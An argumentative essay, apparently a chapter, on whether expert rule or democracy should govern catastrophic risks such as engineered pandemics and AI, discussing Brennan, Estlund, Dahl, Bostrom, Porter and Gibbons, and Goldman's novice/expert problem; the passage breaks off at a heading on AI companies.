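1. It is unjust to take away people's lives, freedom or property by force, or to change their prospects greatly, through a decision that incompetent or morally unreasonable people made, or that anybody made in an incompetent or unreasonable way.
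2. Governments impose such decisions, and voters choose governments.
3. Many voters are incompetent.
4. Universal suffrage is therefore unjust, and most democracies should let only competent citizens vote.

Brennan calls the first premise the competence principle and defends it by imagining bad juries. One jury pays no attention to the trial and convicts anyway. Another convicts a man because he is a Muslim. No government should enforce these verdicts, even if the defendants happen to be guilty. Deciding other cases well would not justify enforcing them, since each defendant's freedom depends on his own case. So the principle concerns how people reach a decision, not whether the decision is correct. A doctor who prescribes whatever drug a witchdoctor reads in alphabet soup likewise wrongs the patient, even if the drug works.

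Voters also have power over other people. In an electorate of n people, each has 1/n of that power, and Brennan thinks even this tiny share needs a justification. He suggests an exam on basic social science and the candidates, rather like a driving test.

The competence principle is hard to deny for juries. The claim about voters is more doubtful, since newer research suggests that they are less ignorant than Brennan's sources found, and a large electorate can judge well even if many of its members don't. Even if we accept the whole argument, it doesn't justify control by a few experts. It supports excluding incompetent voters, as a driving test excludes dangerous drivers, but not reserving power for the most competent. Brennan says that nearly anyone willing to make the effort could pass a good voter exam, so the competent electorate might still contain millions of people.

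*Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* argues that voters need more competence when a vote has greater consequences. By that standard, decisions about catastrophic risks require a great deal of competence, and even experts might not have enough. The competence principle would then give nobody the right to impose the risk. That might be a reason to stop a dangerous experiment, but it wouldn't settle every case, because stopping vaccine research can also lead to deaths.

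### Surgeons and pilots

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a badly governed city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm and despise the one person who understands navigation. Plato's true pilot must steer "whether other people like or not". Brennan similarly argues that it would be wrong to force someone to be operated on by an incompetent surgeon or to sail with an incompetent captain.

It would be wrong to force a competent adult to have an operation, even if the surgeon were brilliant. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues that a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent, not from medical expertise. The surgeon's skill gives the patient a good reason to consent, and the consent makes it permissible to operate. Patients are further protected by being able to dismiss the surgeon, for example if they discover that the surgeon drinks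 or decide that another year of life is not worth the pain of more treatment.

The pilot seems a better example for Plato, because passengers can't sensibly dismiss a pilot during a storm. Yet they chose to board, and the airline can dismiss the pilot after landing. The passengers also chose where to go, a point the blog Interfluidity (2024) makes about a cartoon that mocks passengers for wanting to fly the plane. The pilot should fly it, but to the place the passengers paid to reach. If the plane had to divert to somewhere they could never leave, they should vote on the destination.

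David Keyt notes that Plato's ship is an argument from analogy, so the differences between a ship and a state matter. One difference is that most people never agreed to live under their government, and they cannot leave it as easily as a passenger can refuse a trip. Even democracies would have hardly any authority if it always required actual consent.

Estlund's solution is what he calls normative consent. If it would be wrong for you to refuse consent to an authority, it has authority over you as if you had consented. For example, if a place with no courts set up fair jury trials, it would be wrong to reject them, partly because every reasonable person can see that trials help to separate the guilty from the innocent. Estlund thinks the same is true of democratic government. An epistocrat might reply that it would be just as wrong to reject rulers who would govern better still. Estlund answers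 that reasonable people may not be able to agree on who those rulers are.

### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006). If being right were enough, the truth of Catholicism would entitle Catholics to rule everybody else, and we would have to settle the religious question to find out who was in charge. Estlund thinks the argument is no better for economists.

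The economist Bryan Caplan objected that a majority bosses people too. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund agreed that bosses can be legitimate, but said that "because I know best" is not a satisfactory reason for being one. Caplan replied, also on Cato Unbound (2006), that it is much more satisfactory than "because there are more of us".

Estlund argues that a democracy has authority because it tends to decide better than chance and because people with very different views can accept its claim to do so. He doesn't think fairness alone is enough, because tossing a coin would also be fair and would save the cost of elections. Caplan is right that numbers alone are a poor reason for authority, but Estlund doesn't rely on them.

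Estlund holds that nobody has authority over others without a justification acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. A mistaken view can still be qualified, but a crazy or vicious one cannot. An atheist's objection to rule by the pope therefore counts, even if the pope is right about God, but a racist's objection to sharing power with other races does not. Estlund does not say exactly which views are qualified.

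In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), Estlund tests this requirement on John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He accepts that education generally helps people govern wisely, but it doesn't follow that the educated govern more wisely than others. If education raises a person's chance of judging a policy correctly by ten percentage points, but the people who get educated share a prejudice that lowers it by fifteen, they will judge better than they would have without schooling but worse than their uneducated neighbours.

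We could correct for known differences by giving the extra votes to a sample of educated people with the same mix of races, classes and genders as the population. But prejudices that no survey can detect, or damaging traits that nobody has thought of, might still be more common in the sample than in the population. Estlund does not claim that they would be, but he thinks a reasonable person could suspect it, given the history of privileged groups ruling others, and that this suspicion is enough to defeat the justification for the extra votes.

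Experts on catastrophic risk may share such a trait. Those in the persuasion tournament were much more likely than the superforecasters to have attended effective altruism meetings. This may not have made their forecasts worse, but people could reasonably wonder whether the same outlook influenced both their choice of career and their estimates of the danger.

### How epistocrats answer

Brennan denies committing the fallacy. He argues that the competence principle only bars incompetent people from being bosses and does not entitle experts to be bosses. This is a good defence of a voter exam, but advocates of expert control need to show that experts have a right to rule, and showing that another group is unfit to rule does not establish that right.

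Brennan also points out that democracies already exclude children, mainly on the grounds that children are incompetent to vote. Reasonable people disagree about whether the limit should be 16 or 18, and some 17-year-olds would vote better than many adults. Adults may also share a bias, for example towards leaving their children large public debts. So the voting age fails Estlund's test too, yet few people consider it a terrible injustice. Brennan thinks an exam would be about as unjust as the voting age, while universal suffrage is much more unjust, about as bad as enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries.

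Estlund acknowledged in 2003 that children were an important challenge to his argument. In *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019), he accepts that both sides want some minimum competence and asks why the minimum should not be higher. One answer is that nearly all ten-year-olds will be able to vote by twenty, so people have about the same power over a lifetime. A voting exam that people can retake looks similar, but anyone who kept failing it would be ruled by others for life.

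That answer fits what Estlund calls symmetrical subjection. In a democracy we are all subject to laws that other people make, but no citizen has a legal power over another that the other does not also have over them. Estlund explores the idea that we have a right to this symmetry. But we may overrule young children for their own good when they are likely to make serious mistakes, and he thinks a large enough gap in competence might similarly override the right to an equal vote. He also allows that epistocracy could in principle be morally better than democracy if it prevented much worse injustices. The strength of his case against expert rule therefore depends partly on how much better experts would decide, which nobody has measured for catastrophes without precedent.

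Mulligan argues that objections like Estlund's would also rule out democracy and every other plausible system, because a reasonable person can object to each of them. Brennan, for example, objects to being ruled by incompetent voters. Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* adds that Estlund's argument does not block every kind of epistocracy. These criticisms are serious, because a test that every government fails is no help in choosing between them. But even if no system is acceptable to everyone, we can prefer one that doesn't require citizens to agree on who is wisest.

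Brennan argues in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* that some forms of epistocracy avoid the objection about hidden bias, and that the objection relies on questionable empirical assumptions when applied to the others. In his earlier article, he also considered an exam that members of oppressed groups failed more often. He said the injustice would lie in the oppression, just as requiring surgeons to have medical degrees is not unjust merely because oppression keeps some people out of medical school. This answers a complaint about fairness, but Estlund's complaint is that the people who pass might make worse decisions.

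### Dahl's case against guardians

Robert Dahl considered nuclear weapons the most favourable case for guardianship because few issues are so complex and none has greater consequences. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture given in Chile and drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, he argued that guardians would need to combine moral understanding, technical knowledge, and the lasting will to pursue the public good instead of their own.

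Nuclear strategy raises moral questions that no physicist or general is specially qualified to answer. Is it right to threaten a war that it would be wrong to fight? Which targets, if any, may a country attack? When would surrender be better than fighting on? Dahl saw no reason to think that the few people who made American nuclear policy were better at answering such questions than anyone else. He thought their specialised work might even dull their moral sense.

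Technical knowledge is also harder to combine than advocates of guardianship assume. People become experts by concentrating on one subject, and no science covers everything a ruler needs. Dahl proposed testing anyone who claims otherwise by having them state their policies in a dozen fields and letting specialists in each examine them. Experts also miss simple things. In 1982 the American centre that watched for incoming missiles still had no reliable emergency power supply.

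In one of Dahl's examples, a government must choose between two strategies. The first would probably prevent nuclear war, but if war came, nearly everyone in the country would die. The second would make war more likely but limit deaths to about a quarter of the population. If the chance of war is 10% under the first and 40% under the second, both strategies have the same expected number of deaths, about a tenth of the population. Experts might supply those percentages, but they have no special knowledge of which strategy is better.

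Expertise also doesn't guarantee consistent choices about risk. Dahl cited an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. Most people prefer the first, but they switch to the second when the same choice is worded differently. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones.

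As for motives, Dahl relied on Lord Acton's maxim that power tends to corrupt and on the record of twentieth-century authoritarian regimes. The leaders of these regimes claimed to be guardians of the common good, and their subordinates gave them distorted information. None of the regimes found a satisfactory way to choose and train good guardians or to remove bad ones. This record is strong evidence against giving anybody unchecked power over a whole country, but it is less relevant to a panel of virologists, because dictators seldom gain power by demonstrating expertise.

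In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko criticises Dahl's defence of democracy, arguing that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. That is surely true, but Dahl's argument doesn't require everyone to be equally capable. Guardianship needs a reliable way to find people who have expertise, moral judgement and honesty, and who keep all three in office. An excellent virologist may have only ordinary moral judgement and may become less honest after ten years in power.

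### Decisions that a people can call its own

Dahl also thought that rule by guardians would stop a people from developing morally, because citizens can learn to act responsibly only by governing themselves and sometimes making mistakes. In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) imagines an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any human or group of humans, and argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to such a ruler. For example, Dahl's worry about selfish guardians might not apply if the machine had no interests of its own.

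Donahue objects that every form of epistocracy, including this one, gives a people too little opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement together. Suppose a country gives up profitable but dangerous virus research to protect its neighbours. If the citizens argued about it and accepted the cost, they have done something admirable together. If a machine decided for them, the neighbours are just as safe, but the citizens have only obeyed. Individuals could still be kind or brave in their own lives, but that would not be an achievement of the people as a whole.

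This objection identifies a loss even under perfect rulers, which an argument from rulers' mistakes cannot do. But it is hard to say how much the loss matters. If democratic control of a virus laboratory led to thousands of extra deaths, the fact that the nation had made its own decision would hardly console the victims' families. The objection is strongest against rulers who take over most important decisions, because a people that leaves one technical field to experts still has many other chances to achieve something.

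### Ruling and delegating

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes objections to epistocracy that depend on its consequences from those that would apply even if its consequences were good. Most of Dahl's objections are of the first kind, so evidence of wise and honest guardians would weaken them. Donahue's objection and Estlund's demand for a justification that reasonable people can accept are of the second kind. Together, these objections make a good case against giving experts permanent power simply because they know more. The case is not absolute, because Estlund allows that a large enough gap in competence might matter more.

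Delegation avoids much of this. A regulator facing Estlund's question can answer that an elected legislature gave it the job and can take it back, so nobody has to agree that regulators are the wisest people in the country. Estlund does not object to judges and officials having more power than other citizens, and Brennan cites the qualifications required of them as evidence that governments already try to follow the competence principle. Citizens' claim to competent decisions is therefore a good argument for appointing qualified regulators, and governments can largely meet it without taking away anyone's vote.

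Hidden bias is still possible in an expert agency, but if it is discovered, the legislature can replace the people responsible. The legislature can also keep the moral choices for itself, which answers part of Dahl's case. And citizens can take some credit for creating a good agency and supervising it well, which greatly weakens Donahue's objection.

Citizens may also obey rules more willingly when they helped to choose who makes them. Lippert-Rasmussen observes that the available options can depend on who decides, so a less skilful choice by the public might have a better result than the experts' best one. Suppose an expert ruler's quarantine plan would save 1,000 lives if everybody followed it, while a plan that elected politicians approved would save 800. If resentment of unelected rulers halves the effect of the first plan, the second saves 300 more lives.

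But an arrangement that is legally delegation can be guardianship in practice. In a passage that Foreign Policy In Focus quotes from his book, Dahl asked what happens if most people know too little to understand "the terms on which we can safely delegate authority". He answered that they have alienated their authority, or given it away, rather than delegated it. He thought this had already happened with nuclear weapons, although Americans still elected the president who commanded them.

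Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that we have reason to obey an expert when doing so makes up for our own unreliability, but only if obedience does not create problems very like the ones it was supposed to solve. If I cannot judge whether a virus is dangerous, I may be equally unable to judge whether the agency in charge is honest or has made a mistake. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which citizens' authorisation of a supposedly superintelligent adviser would become unconditional because nobody would feel qualified to resist its judgement. Delegation therefore needs somebody outside the agency who understands enough to know when to end the arrangement.

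Revoking an expert's power also does not undo what the expert has already done. If a regulator wrongly bans an experiment, a legislature can replace the regulator and allow the experiment a year later. But if the regulator wrongly permits it and a virus escapes, dismissing everyone involved will not reverse the release. The right to dismiss experts therefore protects people much less against irreversible decisions, and for those it matters more that citizens or their representatives have agreed to the risk beforehand.

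## Whether the threat of extinction changes the case for democracy

Objections to expert rule that work for ordinary policies might fail when a mistake could kill everyone. Extinction would end democracy too, so even someone who values equal votes for their own sake has reason to ask whether such votes make extinction more likely. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* (2024), the philosophers Porter and Gibbons consider this question using the theory of John Rawls, who held that justice requires democracy.

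### Choosing rules without knowing your generation

Rawls imagined a group of people, whom he called the parties, choosing principles of justice without knowing their own wealth, talents, beliefs or generation. Since they could belong to any generation, they must choose principles that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Rawls concluded that they would demand equal political liberty, which includes an equal vote and equal access to public office. Porter and Gibbons accept this way of choosing principles but argue that it leads elsewhere:

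1. The parties would care greatly about existential risk, because no generation wants its predecessors to have followed rules that endangered its existence.
2. Voter ignorance, voter irrationality and short-termism all weaken democratic decisions.
3. Some other system might suffer less from these faults, so it is doubtful that democracy always minimises existential risk.
4. The parties therefore have reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice.

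Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. If he is roughly right, even parties in Rawls's original position who cared only about their own generation would worry. Rawls also held that people's basic needs come before their political liberties, since a vote is worth little to someone who is starving.

What Porter and Gibbons call irrationality can be sensible for each voter, because people who abandon a belief that all their friends share may lose those friends, while their one vote will almost certainly change nothing. Short-termism comes largely from elections. Suppose a severe pandemic has a 1% chance of starting in any year. A government that pays for a stockpile of vaccines has only about a 4% chance of needing it within a four-year term, so it will probably seek re-election having paid for vaccines that nobody has needed. Future generations,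 who would benefit most, cannot vote.

If the argument works, societies may try a range of political systems and compare the results, which Porter and Gibbons call political experimentalism. A country could give knowledgeable voters more power, replace elections with a legislature chosen by lot, or combine several systems. It could not become a dictatorship, because Rawls's other requirements, such as freedom of conscience and fair equality of opportunity, would still apply. Rawls thought that justice could not settle in advance whether a country should be capitalist or socialist, because the answer depends on the country's circumstances. Porter and Gibbons think the same may be true of how a country distributes political power.

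They say that they don't know which system would minimise existential risk, and that it could be democracy. The paper also leaves aside Rawls's main argument for equal political liberty, that it supports citizens' self-respect, so they consider the parties' reason to drop the requirement significant but perhaps not decisive. They compare the parties to a man who must bet on several horse races without seeing most of the horses. If a colt hobbles past with three legs in casts, he has reason to doubt that it will win every race, although the other horses could be in worse condition.

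But it takes very little evidence to doubt that democracy *always* minimises the risk, and we could say the same of any system. A rule can also be worth keeping even if it is sometimes wrong. A seat belt occasionally makes a crash deadlier, but nobody can tell beforehand which crash, so we are safer wearing one every time. To justify an exception to democracy, we would need a way to recognise when another system would do better.

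Porter and Gibbons also answer defenders of crowd wisdom. They doubt that voters are competent enough for Condorcet's theorem or Hong and Page's results to apply, and point out that even a wise electorate can choose only among the options on the ballot, which in most elections include nothing about existential risk. Some political scientists say uninformed voters can take cues from parties or newspapers they trust, but many people choose their newspaper because it entertains them or agrees with them. These are good reasons not to assume that crowds will be wise, although newer research is more favorable to voters than the work Porter and Gibbons rely on.

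### Comparing democracies with their rivals

Existing autocracies give little reason to abandon democracy. They are poorer on average and more prone to famine. They reported far fewer COVID-19 deaths than democracies did, but many of them undercounted. More democratic countries generally did better on excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, although the results vary with the countries and methods researchers choose. Hiding deaths is dangerous when a disease is spreading, because other countries need accurate reports to prepare.

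Porter and Gibbons do not dispute that today's democracies outperform today's autocracies. But they argue that liberal institutions, rather than elections, may explain the difference, since most existing autocracies lack both. They say it would be fairer to compare democracies with liberal systems that are not democratic. They also cite the political scientist Stefan Wurster, who argues that democracies have an advantage, at best, only on local environmental problems with easy technical solutions.

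But hardly any such systems exist. Hong Kong under British rule came close, with independent courts, a free press and a governor appointed in London. Its residents kept many of their freedoms after China took over in 1997, but they could not vote out the government in Beijing that imposed a national security law on them in 2020. One example cannot prove that liberal institutions need elections to survive. Still, if voting helps protect a free press, a country that gives up equal votes to reduce existential risk may lose the liberties that Porter and Gibbons want it to keep.

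### Short-termism without elections

Ending elections would remove one cause of short-term thinking, but Porter and Gibbons accept that others would remain, since people under any government tend to neglect dangers that are distant or hard to picture. Unelected officials also face pressures of their own. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, including civil servants in Britain, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. One international official said that staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization respond to the demands of member states, the daily news and rival agencies competing for budgets. The leader of a non-profit said that profit and tenure give scientists little reason to work on safety policy.

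In late 2019, a senior adviser told Nathan and Hyams that the world would probably take pandemic preparation seriously only after something had happened, when it would be too late. The study covered only 16 people, found mainly through personal contacts, so it can't show how common such views are. It also doesn't fully separate experts' short-termism from voters', because elected governments fund many of these agencies. But it shows that an unelected job is not enough to make someone plan for the next century.

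Autocrats can also have short time horizons. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a ruler who expects to stay in power has a reason to invest in the country's future, while one who may soon lose power has a reason to take whatever is available now. A dictator who fears a coup next month may therefore plan less far ahead than a president with three years left in office.

### Experiments that might not end

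Political experimentalism also requires a way to tell whether an experiment has worked. Although we can compare two countries' schools by looking at their pupils, we can't compare their existential risk by waiting to see which one survives. For example, an engineered virus that spreads around the world will kill people in the best-governed country as well as in the one that released it.

Porter and Gibbons suggest judging systems by how well they handle complex, long-term problems in general. A trial could measure how quickly a country detects outbreaks, how many accidents its laboratories have, and whether it maintains its emergency supplies. These measures are sensible, but a government could do well on all of them while secretly developing biological weapons.

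An experiment in government can also be hard to stop, because the people who gain power from it may refuse to give it back. If ten countries each tried a non-democratic system, and each trial had an independent 5% chance of ending in permanent rule by its leaders, the chance of at least one ending that way would be about 40%. Voters can also elect leaders who dismantle democracy, but until those leaders succeed, voters have a legal way to remove them.

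Porter and Gibbons count permanent worldwide oppression as an existential catastrophe, so Rawls's parties, who fear such catastrophes, fear tyranny as well as extinction. They would need to know whether a new system reduced the risk of extinction by more than it increased the risk of permanent oppression, and nobody has estimates of either.

Small, temporary trials would be safer. Porter and Gibbons leave open how gradual experiments should be and which level of government should run them. An elected legislature could give a panel of specialists control over virus research in one region for five years, after which its power would expire unless the legislature renewed it. Democracy already permits that kind of experiment, but it rules out trials that take away some citizens' equal vote, such as a voting exam. Those citizens would have less power to end the trial if it went badly.

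### Bostrom's black ball

Nick Bostrom's argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) concerns how much power governments have rather than who chooses them. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful to some degree, or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

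Nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept such a simple secret for long or confiscated every piece of glass. If even one person in a million were willing to destroy a city and could not be deterred, there would be 8,000 such people in a world of eight billion.

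Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes that nearly everybody opposes, the world cannot reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people want mass destruction. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

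Changing people's motives would not help much. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the danger from technologies like the easy bomb by only 5% or 10%. The reduction is small because we don't know whether devastating civilisation would take one such person or a hundred thousand. If our uncertainty is spread evenly over three to six powers of ten, halving the number of these people lowers it by only about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5% to 10% of the range.

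Bostrom therefore concludes that general protection would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send recordings to an AI system. If the system detected suspicious activity, an officer would review the recording and could send police or a drone. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. Domestic surveillance would not stop states from attacking one another, so a global authority or a dominant superpower would have to be able to restrain them. It might be too late to build all this after a black ball appeared, so the surveillance might have to be ready beforehand.

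Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, and he does not recommend the surveillance system all things considered. The blog post *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* questions his assumptions, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development may not be inevitable. The rarity of such people is reassuring about weapons that need many users, but much less so about a virus that one person could release.

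Bostrom himself raises the most serious objection, which is that a world government captured by a harmful ideology or a special interest might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Suppose that surveillance reduced the chance of devastation this century from 20% to 5%, and that civilisation would recover from nine out of ten such disasters. Surveillance would then reduce the chance of permanent ruin by 1.5 percentage points. If it also created more than a 1.5% chance of permanent tyranny, it would increase existential risk overall, although it could still save a very large number of lives. The chance of tyranny would be higher if AI let a few people run the system without much help.

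Bostrom suggests designing the system so that several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use it. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one during a crisis. Both suggestions are reasonable, but no government has shown that such safeguards would last for a century. His argument also does not favour rule by experts, because the policing he has in mind targets acts that more than 99% of people oppose, and a democracy could vote for that. If anything, such a powerful system makes it more important that citizens can dismiss whoever controls it.

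He also lists narrower measures, such as checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories and letting only a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. These measures would not protect against every possible black ball, but they would address known dangers without mass surveillance.

### What citizens' own choices would pay for

Governments could do much more of this kind of prevention without overriding anybody. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use US agencies' ordinary methods to estimate what it would be worth to Americans. These methods start from the trade-offs people accept between money and risk in their own lives. If 10,000 workers each want an extra $700 to take an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they want $7 million for one expected death, so an agency values preventing that death at $7 million.

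Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the risk at about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. They propose a ten-year programme, costing less than $400 billion, that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, AI safety research, and wastewater monitoring for new pathogens.

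Suppose the programme reduced the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 180,000 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. The benefits come later than the costs, so Shulman and Thornley discount this sum by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive. The programme therefore passes the test even if we ignore foreigners and future generations.

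The 0.1 percentage point reduction is the weak point, because it is a judgement, not a measurement. On these figures, the programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 points, or roughly a thirtieth of the total, which sounds achievable. But if the true risk were a tenth as large, the programme would have to remove about a third of it to break even. The result therefore still depends partly on expert forecasts that nobody can check in time.

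The case for preventing pandemics is firmer because it can rest on past events. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1% chance of starting each year, reducing the chance to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic part of the programme would cost. The US government spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019.

Shulman and Thornley contrast this approach with a policy that treats the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad. Such a policy might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would soon reject it. They think it would also add little safety, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and later ones have less risk left to remove. If one measure halves the chance that an engineered virus escapes and another halves the chance that an escape becomes an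 existential catastrophe, whichever is adopted first removes half of the original risk and the other removes only a quarter. The government can still count what people would pay to protect the distant future. If Americans would pay $5 a year each, that would provide $1.65 billion a year, which could build extensive refuges for rebuilding civilisation.

These calculations partly support Porter and Gibbons. If citizens' own choices justify far more prevention than they get, their democracy is failing to act on what they value. Shulman and Thornley blame familiar causes, including widespread ignorance of the risks and politicians' lack of incentives. But their remedy would not change who can vote. US agencies already have to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, and the government could extend the practice to catastrophes. Specialists would estimate the risks, citizens' choices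 would determine how much weight to give them, and a later Congress could reverse the policy.

However, a method based on small risks at work may not capture how people feel about the end of civilisation. It also cannot be used to decide who should pay. In *The Limits of Cost/Benefit Analysis When Disasters Loom*, Rose-Ackerman objects that cost-benefit analysis treats all benefits and costs equally, and argues that states should seek the public's views on policies to limit such risks. A programme of vaccines and wastewater monitoring would not settle whether an AI company should be allowed to train its next model. If the company's own experts say it should, the public needs some way to know whose interests those experts serve.

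## Who chooses the experts and whose interests they serve

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, posed the modern version of the problem, in which a novice must decide which of two apparent experts to trust when they contradict each other. A legislature that wants to give the best experts control of AI or virus research is in the novice's position, because it would hardly need them if it could assess the science itself.

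The philosopher John Hardwig thought that a layperson's trust in an expert is always blind. Goldman was more hopeful, and proposed that laypeople judge experts by their arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and by how many other experts agree with them.

### Five ways to judge an expert

Novices usually can't check the claims in an expert's argument, but they can watch a debate. Goldman takes it as some sign that one expert knows more if that expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that well-prepared debaters will do better than genuine experts unskilled at debating, which may be partly why disputes about climate change persist. Debates about superintelligence are even harder to judge, because no experiment has yet settled any of the main points.

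Counting experts looks easier. But if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's word. Goldman showed this with the same arithmetic of odds that gave the best weights for voters. If X and Y are warnings from two experts, D means that the danger is real, and P(X | D) is the probability of X given D, the two warnings together multiply the odds of danger by

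P(X | D)/P(X | not D) × P(Y | X and D)/P(Y | X and not D).

Suppose an expert would warn about an AI system 80% of the time if it were dangerous and 20% of the time if it were safe. The warning multiplies the odds of danger by 4. If a colleague would repeat the warning 90% of the time whether or not it was correct, the repetition leaves those odds unchanged. If the colleague instead checks the reasoning, and would endorse a correct warning 90% of the time and a mistaken one 30% of the time, the endorsement multiplies the odds by another 3, for a total of 12.

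In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers may, for example, have chosen their guru carefully, in which case a large following is evidence of the guru's reliability.

Novices must work out which of an expert's colleagues checked the reasoning and which just repeated it. Levy argues that this takes expertise in the field. Scientists are right to rely heavily on one another, and some papers have hundreds of authors, none of whom could repeat all the work. An outsider can't easily tell this healthy reliance from the "groupthink" that climate change deniers complain of.

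Credentials are a form of agreement too, since established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider basic. Goldman cites a critique of the mental health professions by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found many credentials but doubtful expertise. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone understands how to build AI systems, but not that they could control one far more capable than any human, because no examiner has done that.

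Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice in 2000 could not work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether it happens. If astronomers are repeatedly right about such predictions, novices can trust them without learning astronomy, and can also trust the students they train and the colleagues they recommend.

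Nobody has a track record on extinction that novices can verify, and accuracy in short-range forecasting has not shown who is right about it. Credentials and agreement among experts are also weaker evidence of expertise here, because they are worth most when they trace back to someone whose record novices have verified.

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to discover. Goldman describes a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This is a good reason to want a second opinion from somebody else, but it doesn't prove that the companies' researchers were dishonest, since companies may mostly fund studies of drugs they expect to do well. A second opinion from within the field won't help if the whole field has the same interest.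 Goldman gives the example of researchers who habitually exaggerate their evidence to attract funding.

Levy concludes that people can use these tests only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. Someone who starts by trusting the wrong people will use the same tests to find more of them. This conclusion seems too pessimistic about drug trials, where people can eventually see whether patients recover, but it is about right for unprecedented catastrophes.

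### Rigging the selection

If nobody can prove who the best experts are, people in power may pick the ones who suit them. In *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture*, Gibbons describes two ways an institution can be made to serve those who run it or lobby it. In selection capture, incumbents rig the process that is supposed to identify knowledgeable people. In interest-group capture, lobbyists influence the resulting decisions. Few citizens will read a bill on laboratory safety, but a company whose profits depend on the bill will study it closely and notice how each legislator votes.

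One advantage of epistocracy might be that well-informed voters keep a closer watch on their representatives. Gibbons points out that this advantage disappears if incumbents choose the voters for their loyalty.

Suppose two parties have equal support and the one in government may write a voter exam. It finds questions that 70% of its own supporters can answer but only 60% of the opposition's can. If everyone who passes the exam votes, the governing party wins 54% to 46%.

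Gibbons thinks critics exaggerate how easy this would be. The opposition could go to court, and American judges have sometimes struck down electoral districts that politicians drew to favour a racial group. It could also coach its supporters on the questions it expected. In the example, it would draw level by teaching a quarter of those who would otherwise fail. However, Gibbons admits that neither remedy is dependable. The US Supreme Court decided in 2019 that federal courts could not rule on districts drawn for party advantage, and picking questions that a party's supporters can already answer is much easier than teaching millions of people the answers.

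Gibbons grants that capture is a serious problem for epistocracy, but argues that many accepted institutions have it too. A government with the power to punish misinformation can punish its opponents' falsehoods and ignore its allies'. A government that controls immigration or taxes can influence who lives in the country, and so who votes there. Courts may find a rigged voter exam easier to stop than a rigged tax, because everybody expects governments to collect taxes.

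This is a good answer to anyone who thinks any risk of capture rules out an institution, but it is less reassuring about a small committee with decisive power over a catastrophic risk. The opposition can coach voters for an exam, but coaching can't get anyone onto a committee whose members the president appoints. If 60 specialists are fully qualified and 15 of them think the danger is negligible, the president can fill all ten seats from those 15. Every member would have excellent credentials, so any single appointment would be hard to challenge.

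The choice of experts can affect the answer even if nobody tries to rig it. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed European specialists in AI policy, mostly academics, policymakers and staff of non-profits. Of the 22 who answered the first round, 55% were especially concerned about concentration of power as a risk to democratic societies, a larger share than for any other risk. Several said they worried more about harm to society in the near and medium term than about existential risk. A panel of safety researchers from American AI companies would probably have ranked extinction much higher.

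### Who decides inside the AI companies

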